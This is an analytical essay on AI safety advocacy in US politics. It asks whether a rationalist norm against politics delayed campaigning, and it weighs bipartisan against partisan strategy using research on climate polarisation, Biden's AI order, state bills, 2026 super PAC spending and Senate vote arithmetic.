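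The timing mostly fits. Flynn's campaign talked about pandemics and not about AI, although many of his supporters cared about both. Once ChatGPT had set the companies racing in public, silence could no longer prevent anything, and within months Yudkowsky was writing in *TIME*. CSET's work fits badly, because it was discussing AI and national security with officials from 2019, so its funders evidently didn't think governments should hear as little as possible about the technology.

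Grace's article gives a second version of the fear, taken from a post by Scott Alexander, in which campaigners would slow down the most careful American companies and let more reckless ones take the lead. This is an argument against one policy, and people who accept it can still work for others, such as export controls. It also explains why people who were willing to talk to officials weren't willing to ask them for a pause.

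Alexander's other argument was that agitating for slower progress would betray friends of the safety community who worked at AI companies. Grace suspected many people disliked any project that would bring them into conflict with others. She agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject, but thought the taboo needed an explanation too. Her long list of reasons and motives does not include the belief that politics damages people's reasoning. She had argued about the subject with colleagues for months, so if the slogan had been the main obstacle, she should have heard it often.

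### Engineers and the basement genius

Critics and defenders of the norm agree that the community recruited heavily from mathematics and computer science. Elmore, one of the 17 experts, thought these people unconsciously wanted the solution to be technical and had persuaded themselves that the work they found fun was the best way to save the world. Another, Jamie Bernardi, blamed a general mistrust of governments among rationalists and too little faith that people could coordinate. Yudkowsky described similar views of government in 2011, but he held them as a libertarian, and they would have discouraged him from relying on legislators even if he had never written about politics and bias.

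In the 2023 thread, a researcher who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute gave a simpler explanation, that there were too few people. Around 2019, the institute's staff foresaw that researchers worried about AI's present harms and those worried about extinction might become public enemies. They had specific ideas for preventing this, such as visiting each other's conferences, but nobody had time to carry them out. Dozens of topics that each deserved a whole organisation got about a fifth of one junior employee's time. Senior staff were busy with work such as Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which people at the United Nations later read. The researcher recalled that in 2019 most LessWrong members would have thought Ord's dealings with the UN a waste of time.

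Beliefs about how AI would arrive made that attitude reasonable. Several commenters remembered that in the early 2000s people expected a brilliant programmer to build the first superhuman AI in a basement, and expected it to then improve itself too fast for any government to react. People who believed this had little reason to build relationships with senators. Training the best models now takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, which governments can count and restrict, but few people foresaw this early enough to plan for it. One researcher at an AI company had expected the subject to become mainstream gradually, and would have wanted more "huge asks" ready for politicians if they had known how suddenly it would happen.

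The basement theory explains MIRI especially well, because MIRI held it longest and worked hardest on the technical problem. It doesn't explain the slow start after OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that large companies would probably lead. One commenter blamed Covid for distracting people that year.

### What is left for the norm

People with less exposure to LessWrong broadly did engage sooner, as we would expect if the norm held people back. Matheny co-chaired the task force that wrote a national strategic plan for AI research in 2016, and most of the policy staff the Washington commenter knew were already working before 2022 and rarely used the site. MIRI, whose co-founder had written the 2007 essay, didn't make policy its priority until 2024.

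But several other explanations predict the same order. People in Washington also had less technical training. The commenter there said that most of them put the chance of extinction at between 0.5% and 10%, compared with 30% or more for many on LessWrong, so they cared more about policies that would help if AI turned out to be merely disruptive. And people who enjoy politics move to Washington and have less time for forums, whatever the forums' rules are.

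Technical people who had feared AI for years but had never heard of the slogan would help show whether the norm delayed campaigning. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other computer scientists who began to warn of extinction in 2023 had no such norm to overcome, and they started campaigning at about the same time as Yudkowsky. But they had become seriously worried only recently, so they had no reason to campaign earlier. The comparison mainly shows that ChatGPT and its successors changed what people thought was possible.

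If the norm were the cause, we would also expect the same people to have avoided other kinds of politics. Flynn's campaign and the donors who supported him are evidence against that explanation.

The best direct evidence that the norm helped cause the unpreparedness comes from a 2022 contest that offered prizes for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk. One of its organisers recalled in the 2023 thread that it was very controversial on LessWrong, essentially because it seemed too political. The organiser thought such norms fair for a research forum, but said they had "a chilling effect" on people who wanted to do advocacy that many members later considered necessary. Another commenter said the controversy had repelled talented writers. This is the harm that critics describe, and it happened a few months before the advocacy became urgent. But the evidence comes from only one contest, and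 the organisers themselves found most of the entries poor.

Others in the thread recalled resistance higher up. According to one, people at MIRI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, a related non-profit that taught reasoning, actively opposed any push to persuade the masses. They feared that it would distort their own thinking and attract supporters who couldn't argue to the site's standard. Another said that MIRI and the centre considered politics hostile to clear thinking, which they thought essential to solving the technical problem. This applies the 2007 essay's reasoning to a research programme instead of a blog. In the same year as the thread, an effective altruist wrote that the slogan might be the rationalist idea that had "aged worst", but had less evidence and admitted to relying on social experience and intuition.

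These recollections make it likely that the norm delayed public advocacy by the people closest to LessWrong, perhaps by a few years. It can't have mattered nearly as much for the funders and officials in Washington. Even at MIRI, it was probably not the main obstacle to advocacy. The institute turned to politics after its leaders lost hope of solving the technical problem in time, and Yudkowsky wrote for *TIME* without retracting what he had written about politics in 2007.

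## Does taking a partisan side help or hurt AI safety law?

By 2026 AI safety advocates were lobbying, organising and funding campaigns. Few still asked whether to take part in politics at all, but they disagreed about whether to work through one party. Some wanted every bill to have sponsors from both parties, while others thought one party willing to fight for a law would help more than a few mild supporters in each. People who warn against taking sides usually cite climate change, on which American voters and politicians split by party and a new administration often undoes what the last one did.

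### How an issue comes to belong to a party

The process usually starts with politicians. Most voters have no settled opinion on whether AI developers should report safety tests to the government, so they adopt the views of leaders they trust. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that when party leaders disagree, the people who follow politics most closely become the most divided, because they hear their own side's message and learn to resist the other side's. People who pay little attention hear neither message clearly, so their opinions change less.

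Gabriel Lenz used surveys that had interviewed the same people several times to test whether voters more often adopt their leaders' views or choose leaders who already share their own. He reports in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that people who learned where a candidate stood tended to adopt the candidate's position, and seldom changed candidates because of it.

Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope ran an experiment on this in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues, such as the minimum wage, so the researchers could truthfully tell some people that he supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. Republicans moved towards whichever position they heard he held, and strong Republicans were among those who moved most.

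The last stage is harder to reverse. Once activists and donors treat a position as a sign of loyalty, a politician who departs from it risks losing a primary, the election in which a party chooses its candidate. The leaders who helped create the division then can't end it by changing their minds.

Presidents are especially likely to start this process, even by accident. Frances Lee found in *Dividers, Not Uniters* (2008) that US senators voted more along party lines on subjects a president had put on the agenda, including subjects with little ideological content, such as space and science. A president's success helps the president's party at the next election, so the other party has a reason to withhold its votes. An AI bill could become partisan this way even if nobody had an ideological objection to it.

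### Quiet policymaking and open conflict

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why US policy on many subjects barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. In the quiet periods, a small group of officials, congressional committees and interest groups controls the subject, describes it as technical and makes small adjustments. Then a disaster, a campaign or a new way of describing the subject brings in outsiders such as presidents, party leaders and journalists, and policy can change abruptly in either direction.

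One of their main examples is nuclear power. In the 1950s, a single government commission and a friendly committee in Congress controlled nuclear policy, and the public heard mostly about cheap, clean energy. From the late 1960s, critics drew attention to accidents and waste, and took their case to courts, state regulators and other congressional committees. The commission and its allies in Congress lost control within about a decade.

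AI policy has also moved from quiet work by experts to open conflict. When effective altruist donors funded a think tank in Washington in 2019, they joined a small group of specialists. By 2026, governors, senators, trade unions and billionaires were all fighting over AI, and experts who preferred to work quietly could no longer simply choose to do so.

But prominence only gives the parties an opportunity to divide over an issue, and someone then has to take it. The hole in the ozone layer was front-page news in the 1980s, yet in 1988, under a Republican president, the Senate voted 83 to 0 to approve the treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible. The evidence of damage was clear, and the main manufacturers came to accept a ban. Gun control did come to divide the parties. Politicians had mostly treated it as a question of crime prevention until activists took over the National Rifle Association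 at its 1977 convention and turned its focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending gun rights.

LessWrong members have argued about how much advocates can do to keep AI safety from becoming partisan. One thought AI safety was in a much worse position than necessary, partly because people working on AI governance had in effect "thrown in" with the Democrats and alienated Trump's supporters. Another expected the issue to become partisan by 2028 whatever rationalists and effective altruists did, because American parties eventually divide over almost everything that voters care about. This second member suggested keeping the issue quiet for as long as possible and passing useful bills in the meantime.

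That advice would have been easier to follow in 2020. Since then, residents have fought data centres and companies have released new models regardless of what AI safety groups did. The groups can still decide whose sponsorship to seek and whether to blame one party for the danger.

### What research on climate change supports

Republicans and Democrats in the United States once held similar views on global warming. In *A Widening Gap* (2008), Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright used Gallup polls to show that in the late 1990s nearly half of each group thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. The scientific evidence had become stronger in the meantime, so ignorance of the science can't explain why the parties moved apart.

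Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins (2012) combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*. They found that what politicians said and how they voted had a large effect on public concern, as did the state of the economy. Publishing more scientific information for the public had only a small effect. This is discouraging for AI safety groups that expect to win over a hostile party with another technical report.

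In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that American news coverage of climate change contained more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones, and that Republican scepticism tended to grow after Democrats spoke up. This is awkward for the many advocates who blame the partisan split on oil companies and Republican politicians. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice-president, may have persuaded many Democrats while also leading Republicans to see climate change as a Democratic issue. The timing doesn't prove that the messages caused the scepticism, because something else, such as a bill in Congress, could have produced both.

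An experiment avoids that problem. In *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, Leaf Van Boven, Phillip Ehret and David Sherman (2018) showed people climate policies and varied the party named as supporting each one. Both Democrats and Republicans preferred a policy when their own party backed it. Most of the Republicans surveyed accepted that the climate was changing, so their opposition to a policy could depend more on who proposed it than on whether they believed in climate change.

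This research supports the advice to find Republican sponsors early and to be careful about famous Democratic ones. It gives less support to the idea that AI must follow the same path as climate. The oil industry had much to lose from almost any climate law, whereas AI companies have funded political groups on both sides of the argument over regulation. A carbon tax also raises everybody's fuel bills, while a rule on testing AI models has no noticeable cost for most voters. The partisan split over climate took more than a decade to develop, and AI laws may need to pass sooner than that.

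### Biden's order and its repeal

One test case is the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. A president can issue such an order without Congress. Among other things, the order required companies training the most powerful models to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans called the order dangerous, said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and promised to repeal it. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

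A few months later, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy discussed the order with LessWrong readers. One reader argued that it had made AI safety partisan even though the people who asked for it hadn't behaved like partisans. In this reader's account, they had taken technical proposals to whoever was in power, and the Biden administration's decision to adopt some of them was alone enough to create lasting Republican opposition to a subject that had been fairly neutral.

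Another reader doubted that the opposition would last, arguing that Republicans only weakly opposed whatever Biden had supported and that some in Congress were already backing protection for AI whistleblowers. Green-Lowe agreed. He said the Republican staff he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting to hear the Trump administration's position.

He still thought asking for the order had been careless. He had advised other advocates to "insist that the bills you endorse have co-sponsors from both parties", and an executive order can't have co-sponsors. He also thought the order would do little for safety. A company could have reported that its model seemed dangerous and then released it anyway. Real safety would have required further laws, and going around Congress made those harder to pass. The first reader replied that many people had expected Congress to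 do nothing for years, which made an order attractive to anyone who thought time was short. Having to report bad results also gives a company some reason to avoid them.

Green-Lowe had the better argument about durability, since the order lasted less than 15 months. He went too far in concluding that bipartisan advocacy is harmless. Finding a Republican sponsor takes time and usually means weakening the bill, and if a group won't endorse anything without one, Republican legislators can together block its endorsement by refusing to sponsor. Nobody knows how Republicans would have treated AI safety without the order. Technology investors who disliked regulation were already moving towards Trump in 2024, and he might have made them the same promises anyway.

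### The fight over state laws

While the federal government repealed its own AI rules, states kept writing new ones. Some AI companies and their investors asked Congress for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a large budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. No Democrat voted for it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, later said she hadn't known about the AI provision and would have voted no if she had.

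Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected to the provision, as did 17 Republican governors. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

That vote is weaker evidence that AI isn't partisan than supporters of regulation often claim. Ted Cruz of Texas, the provision's main champion, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed and he knew he would lose, and other Republicans probably did the same. Senators could also oppose the provision to let states run their own affairs or to protect musicians from AI imitations, without wanting any law about catastrophic risk. The vote does show that Republican leaders couldn't keep their party united on AI, even in a bill their president badly wanted.

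They tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened some states with the loss of broadband money. The order couldn't cancel a state law by itself, as Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had pointed out. In February 2026, according to Axios, the White House told the Republican sponsor of an AI transparency bill in Utah that it categorically opposed the bill. Party leaders normally signal their positions this way, but here a Republican president was opposing a bill from his own party.

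### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act, the safety bill that Alex Bores sponsored, passed the state Senate 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22 in June 2025. Democrats held 41 seats in the Senate and 103 in the Assembly, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican assembly members must have voted for it. As members of the minority party, they risked little by supporting a bill that would pass anyway, but few would have done so if opposing AI safety laws had already been part of being a Republican.

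California's SB 53, the milder successor to the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, is a less informative case. Democrats held three-quarters of the seats in both chambers, so Scott Wiener could pass it without Republican votes.

Democrats caused much of the difficulty in both states. Newsom vetoed California's bill, and in December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul considerably weakened New York's RAISE Act before signing it. When one party controls a state, the argument over AI takes place within that party, and companies lobby its governor. Loyalty to the Democrats would not have helped an advocate in either dispute, because there were loyal Democrats on both sides.

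### What voters in each party think

Polls show little sign that ordinary Republicans and Democrats are divided over AI. Gallup reported in *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. The Pew Research Center found in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI.

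Pew did find one partisan gap, with 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusting the US government to regulate AI effectively. That may have little to do with AI, because people trust the government more when their own party runs it. The gap could easily reverse if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028.

These surveys were taken in 2025, before the election campaigns described below, and the agreement they found is fragile. Support for safety rules could fall when people learn that the other party wrote them. In an NBC News poll that Transformer cited in April 2026, AI had lower net favorability (positive minus negative views) among voters than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Feeling that strong will attract politicians from both parties, who may propose different remedies.

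Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, shows that a conservative can support strict rules. In September 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI put their systems through a federal testing programme before release. Hawley argues from conservative premises, such as the dignity of work, the protection of children and suspicion of technology companies. He has also worked with Democrats on bills about job losses and chatbots for minors. In one count, AI safety advocates found that 39 members of Congress, 18 of them Republicans, had publicly discussed superhuman AI or loss of control by mid-2026, though voting against a president over a danger is much riskier politically than talking about it.

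Trump has been hard to predict. On 14 September 2026, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

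Barber and Pope's experiment suggests that these statements matter more than the polls. If Trump settled on guardrails, many Republican voters would probably follow, and if he campaigned against a particular bill, Republican support for it could fall quickly. Because he keeps changing his position, Republicans in Congress have no clear party line to follow, which gives advocates an opportunity that may not last.

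### The money in 2026

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

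Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First's network. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. A smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, got money from two unions of teachers and professors and from the left-wing Working Families Party.

Both large networks ran one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, which means that neither network's donors wanted to depend on which party won. This differs from what AI safety advocates fear most, which is an industry that attaches itself to one party.

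The AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. Most of it went into primaries, where Sledge found $50.7 million of spending in federal records. Shortly before the general election, he calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Observers told him that the industry had noticed its own unpopularity. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

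A super PAC looks more successful than it is when it backs candidates in safe races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its overall success rate was 91%, but it was only 56% in the races that money might have changed. White found that AI super PACs also won the safe races, while most of the money they spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.

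Their largest expenditure on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races of the 2026 midterms lost, including those the safety side preferred. The simplest explanation is that it was a very bad year for Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and nine Senate seats, and won the national House vote by about 14 percentage points. Republicans who had never mentioned AI lost as well. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in key races, but the Republican losses are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking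 AI money.

The local ballot measures are better evidence, because people voted directly on data centres, with no party named beside the question. According to Stan, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. But the places that held these votes were presumably angrier about data centres than average, and opposing one in your own town doesn't necessarily mean you support testing AI models.

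### What the Bores and Wiener races can show

The networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. He ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Stan puts Leading the Future's spending against him at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. Sledge's combined total is lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent in primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

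Leading the Future's opponents spent nearly twice as much as it did and lost, so the race is poor evidence that either side's spending wins elections, although the group's supporters can say that it beat the author of an AI safety law. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters weren't choosing between regulation and none, and the result doesn't show what Manhattan Democrats thought of the RAISE Act.

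One LessWrong commenter considered the race a success for AI safety because Bores lost by about four points, when people had expected him to lose by ten or fifteen. But expectations varied, and Manifold had given him a 42% chance of winning, which is hard to reconcile with an expected ten-point loss. The commenter also thought the industry's open attacks had helped Bores. They may have, but nobody can measure their effect on his vote without seeing how he would have done in the same race without them.

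Politico described Leading the Future's tactic as beating up Bores so badly that other politicians would avoid regulating AI. A single race can't show whether this worked, because the tactic was aimed at legislators elsewhere, who may quietly decide not to sponsor a bill. The best available sign is that the network then largely stayed out of competitive races, which makes its threat less frightening, at least until it raises more money.

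Scott Wiener did win, and will take over Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco in January 2027. He had represented the city for 15 years and was known mainly for his housing laws. His victory shows that writing AI safety bills doesn't end a political career there. But San Francisco and Manhattan both elect Democrats by very large margins, so we can't infer from either race what would happen to a Republican in Ohio who wrote the same kind of bill.

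Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. They found larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. Donors who care about AI may therefore have most influence over which Democrat or Republican a safe district elects. This favours working inside both parties, because donors to one party have no such influence over the other's candidates.

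### Four Republicans, or eleven

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who vote with them (Stevenson 2026, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*), and about 260 of the 435 House seats. The Senate's filibuster rule lets a minority block most bills by prolonging debate, which takes 60 votes to end. The table assumes that all 100 senators vote and the Democrats stay united.

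| Aim | Senate votes needed | Republican senators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Block an ordinary bill | 41 | 0 |
| Pass a budget bill that the filibuster doesn't cover | 51 | 0 |
| End debate on an ordinary bill, such as one on AI testing | 60 | 4 |
| Override the president's veto | 67 | 11 |

For each Democratic senator who refuses to support a bill, one more Republican must vote for it. If three Democrats refuse to support an AI bill because their states want data centres, ending debate takes seven Republican votes. Overriding a veto also takes 290 votes in the House, including about 30 Republicans.

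Some progressives want to abolish the filibuster. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, reports that Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader on 1 December over a challenger who wanted to abolish it, which leaves the rule in place for now. Abolishing it wouldn't help much before 2029 anyway, because Trump could veto a bill that passed with 56 Democratic votes.

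Any federal AI law in the next two years therefore needs either four Republican senators and Trump's signature, or eleven Republican senators and enough House Republicans to override his veto. Hawley is a plausible first vote. The election made the others harder to find, since the Republicans who lost close races were often the ones with the most reason to cooperate with Democrats. Those who remain tend to come from safer states, where they have more to fear from a Trump-backed primary challenger than from a Democrat.

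Sarah Binder, who studies Congress at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that a bill written to attract four Republicans might have to move so far from what Democrats wanted that it would attract a dozen or more, because few senators sit near the middle. If she is right, a bill with enough votes to end debate might also have nearly enough to override a veto. It would be more moderate, perhaps covering safety reporting and whistleblowers. Advocates who believe that only a halt to AI development would be enough may not think it worth passing.

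### What one party can do alone

The new Democratic majority can still do a lot without Republicans. Committee chairs can hold hearings and demand documents from companies and agencies. Democrats can also stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. Forty-one senators can block an ordinary preemption bill, and a budget bill like the one Republicans used in 2025 would now need Democratic votes. A partisan majority is therefore very effective at protecting the laws California and New York have passed, though it can't stop the Justice Department from suing those states.

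Some advocates will want to use these two years to make AI safety a Democratic cause, pass strong bills that Trump vetoes, and wait for a Democratic president. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, expects Democrats to do something similar with other popular proposals, to show voters what they would do after the 2028 election. The strategy has worked before. The Affordable Care Act passed the Senate in 2009 with 60 votes, none of them Republican, and survived years of repeal attempts, largely because millions of people came to depend on the insurance it provided.

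The Inflation Reduction Act, the climate law that Democrats passed alone in 2022, is a less encouraging precedent. Factories and jobs in Republican districts gave it some defenders, but in 2025 Republicans cut back many of its subsidies for clean energy. The cuts were in the same budget bill from which the Senate had just removed the proposed ban on state AI laws.

An AI safety law would probably have weaker defenders than either. Nobody would receive payments from it, and voters wouldn't see the accidents it prevented. If one party passed it alone, its survival might depend on that party continuing to win. A partisan law that lasted four years could still be very valuable to someone who expects those years to be the dangerous ones. But Trump's veto would keep Democrats from passing such a law before 2029, so the people who think time is shortest have the most reason to seek Republican support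 now.
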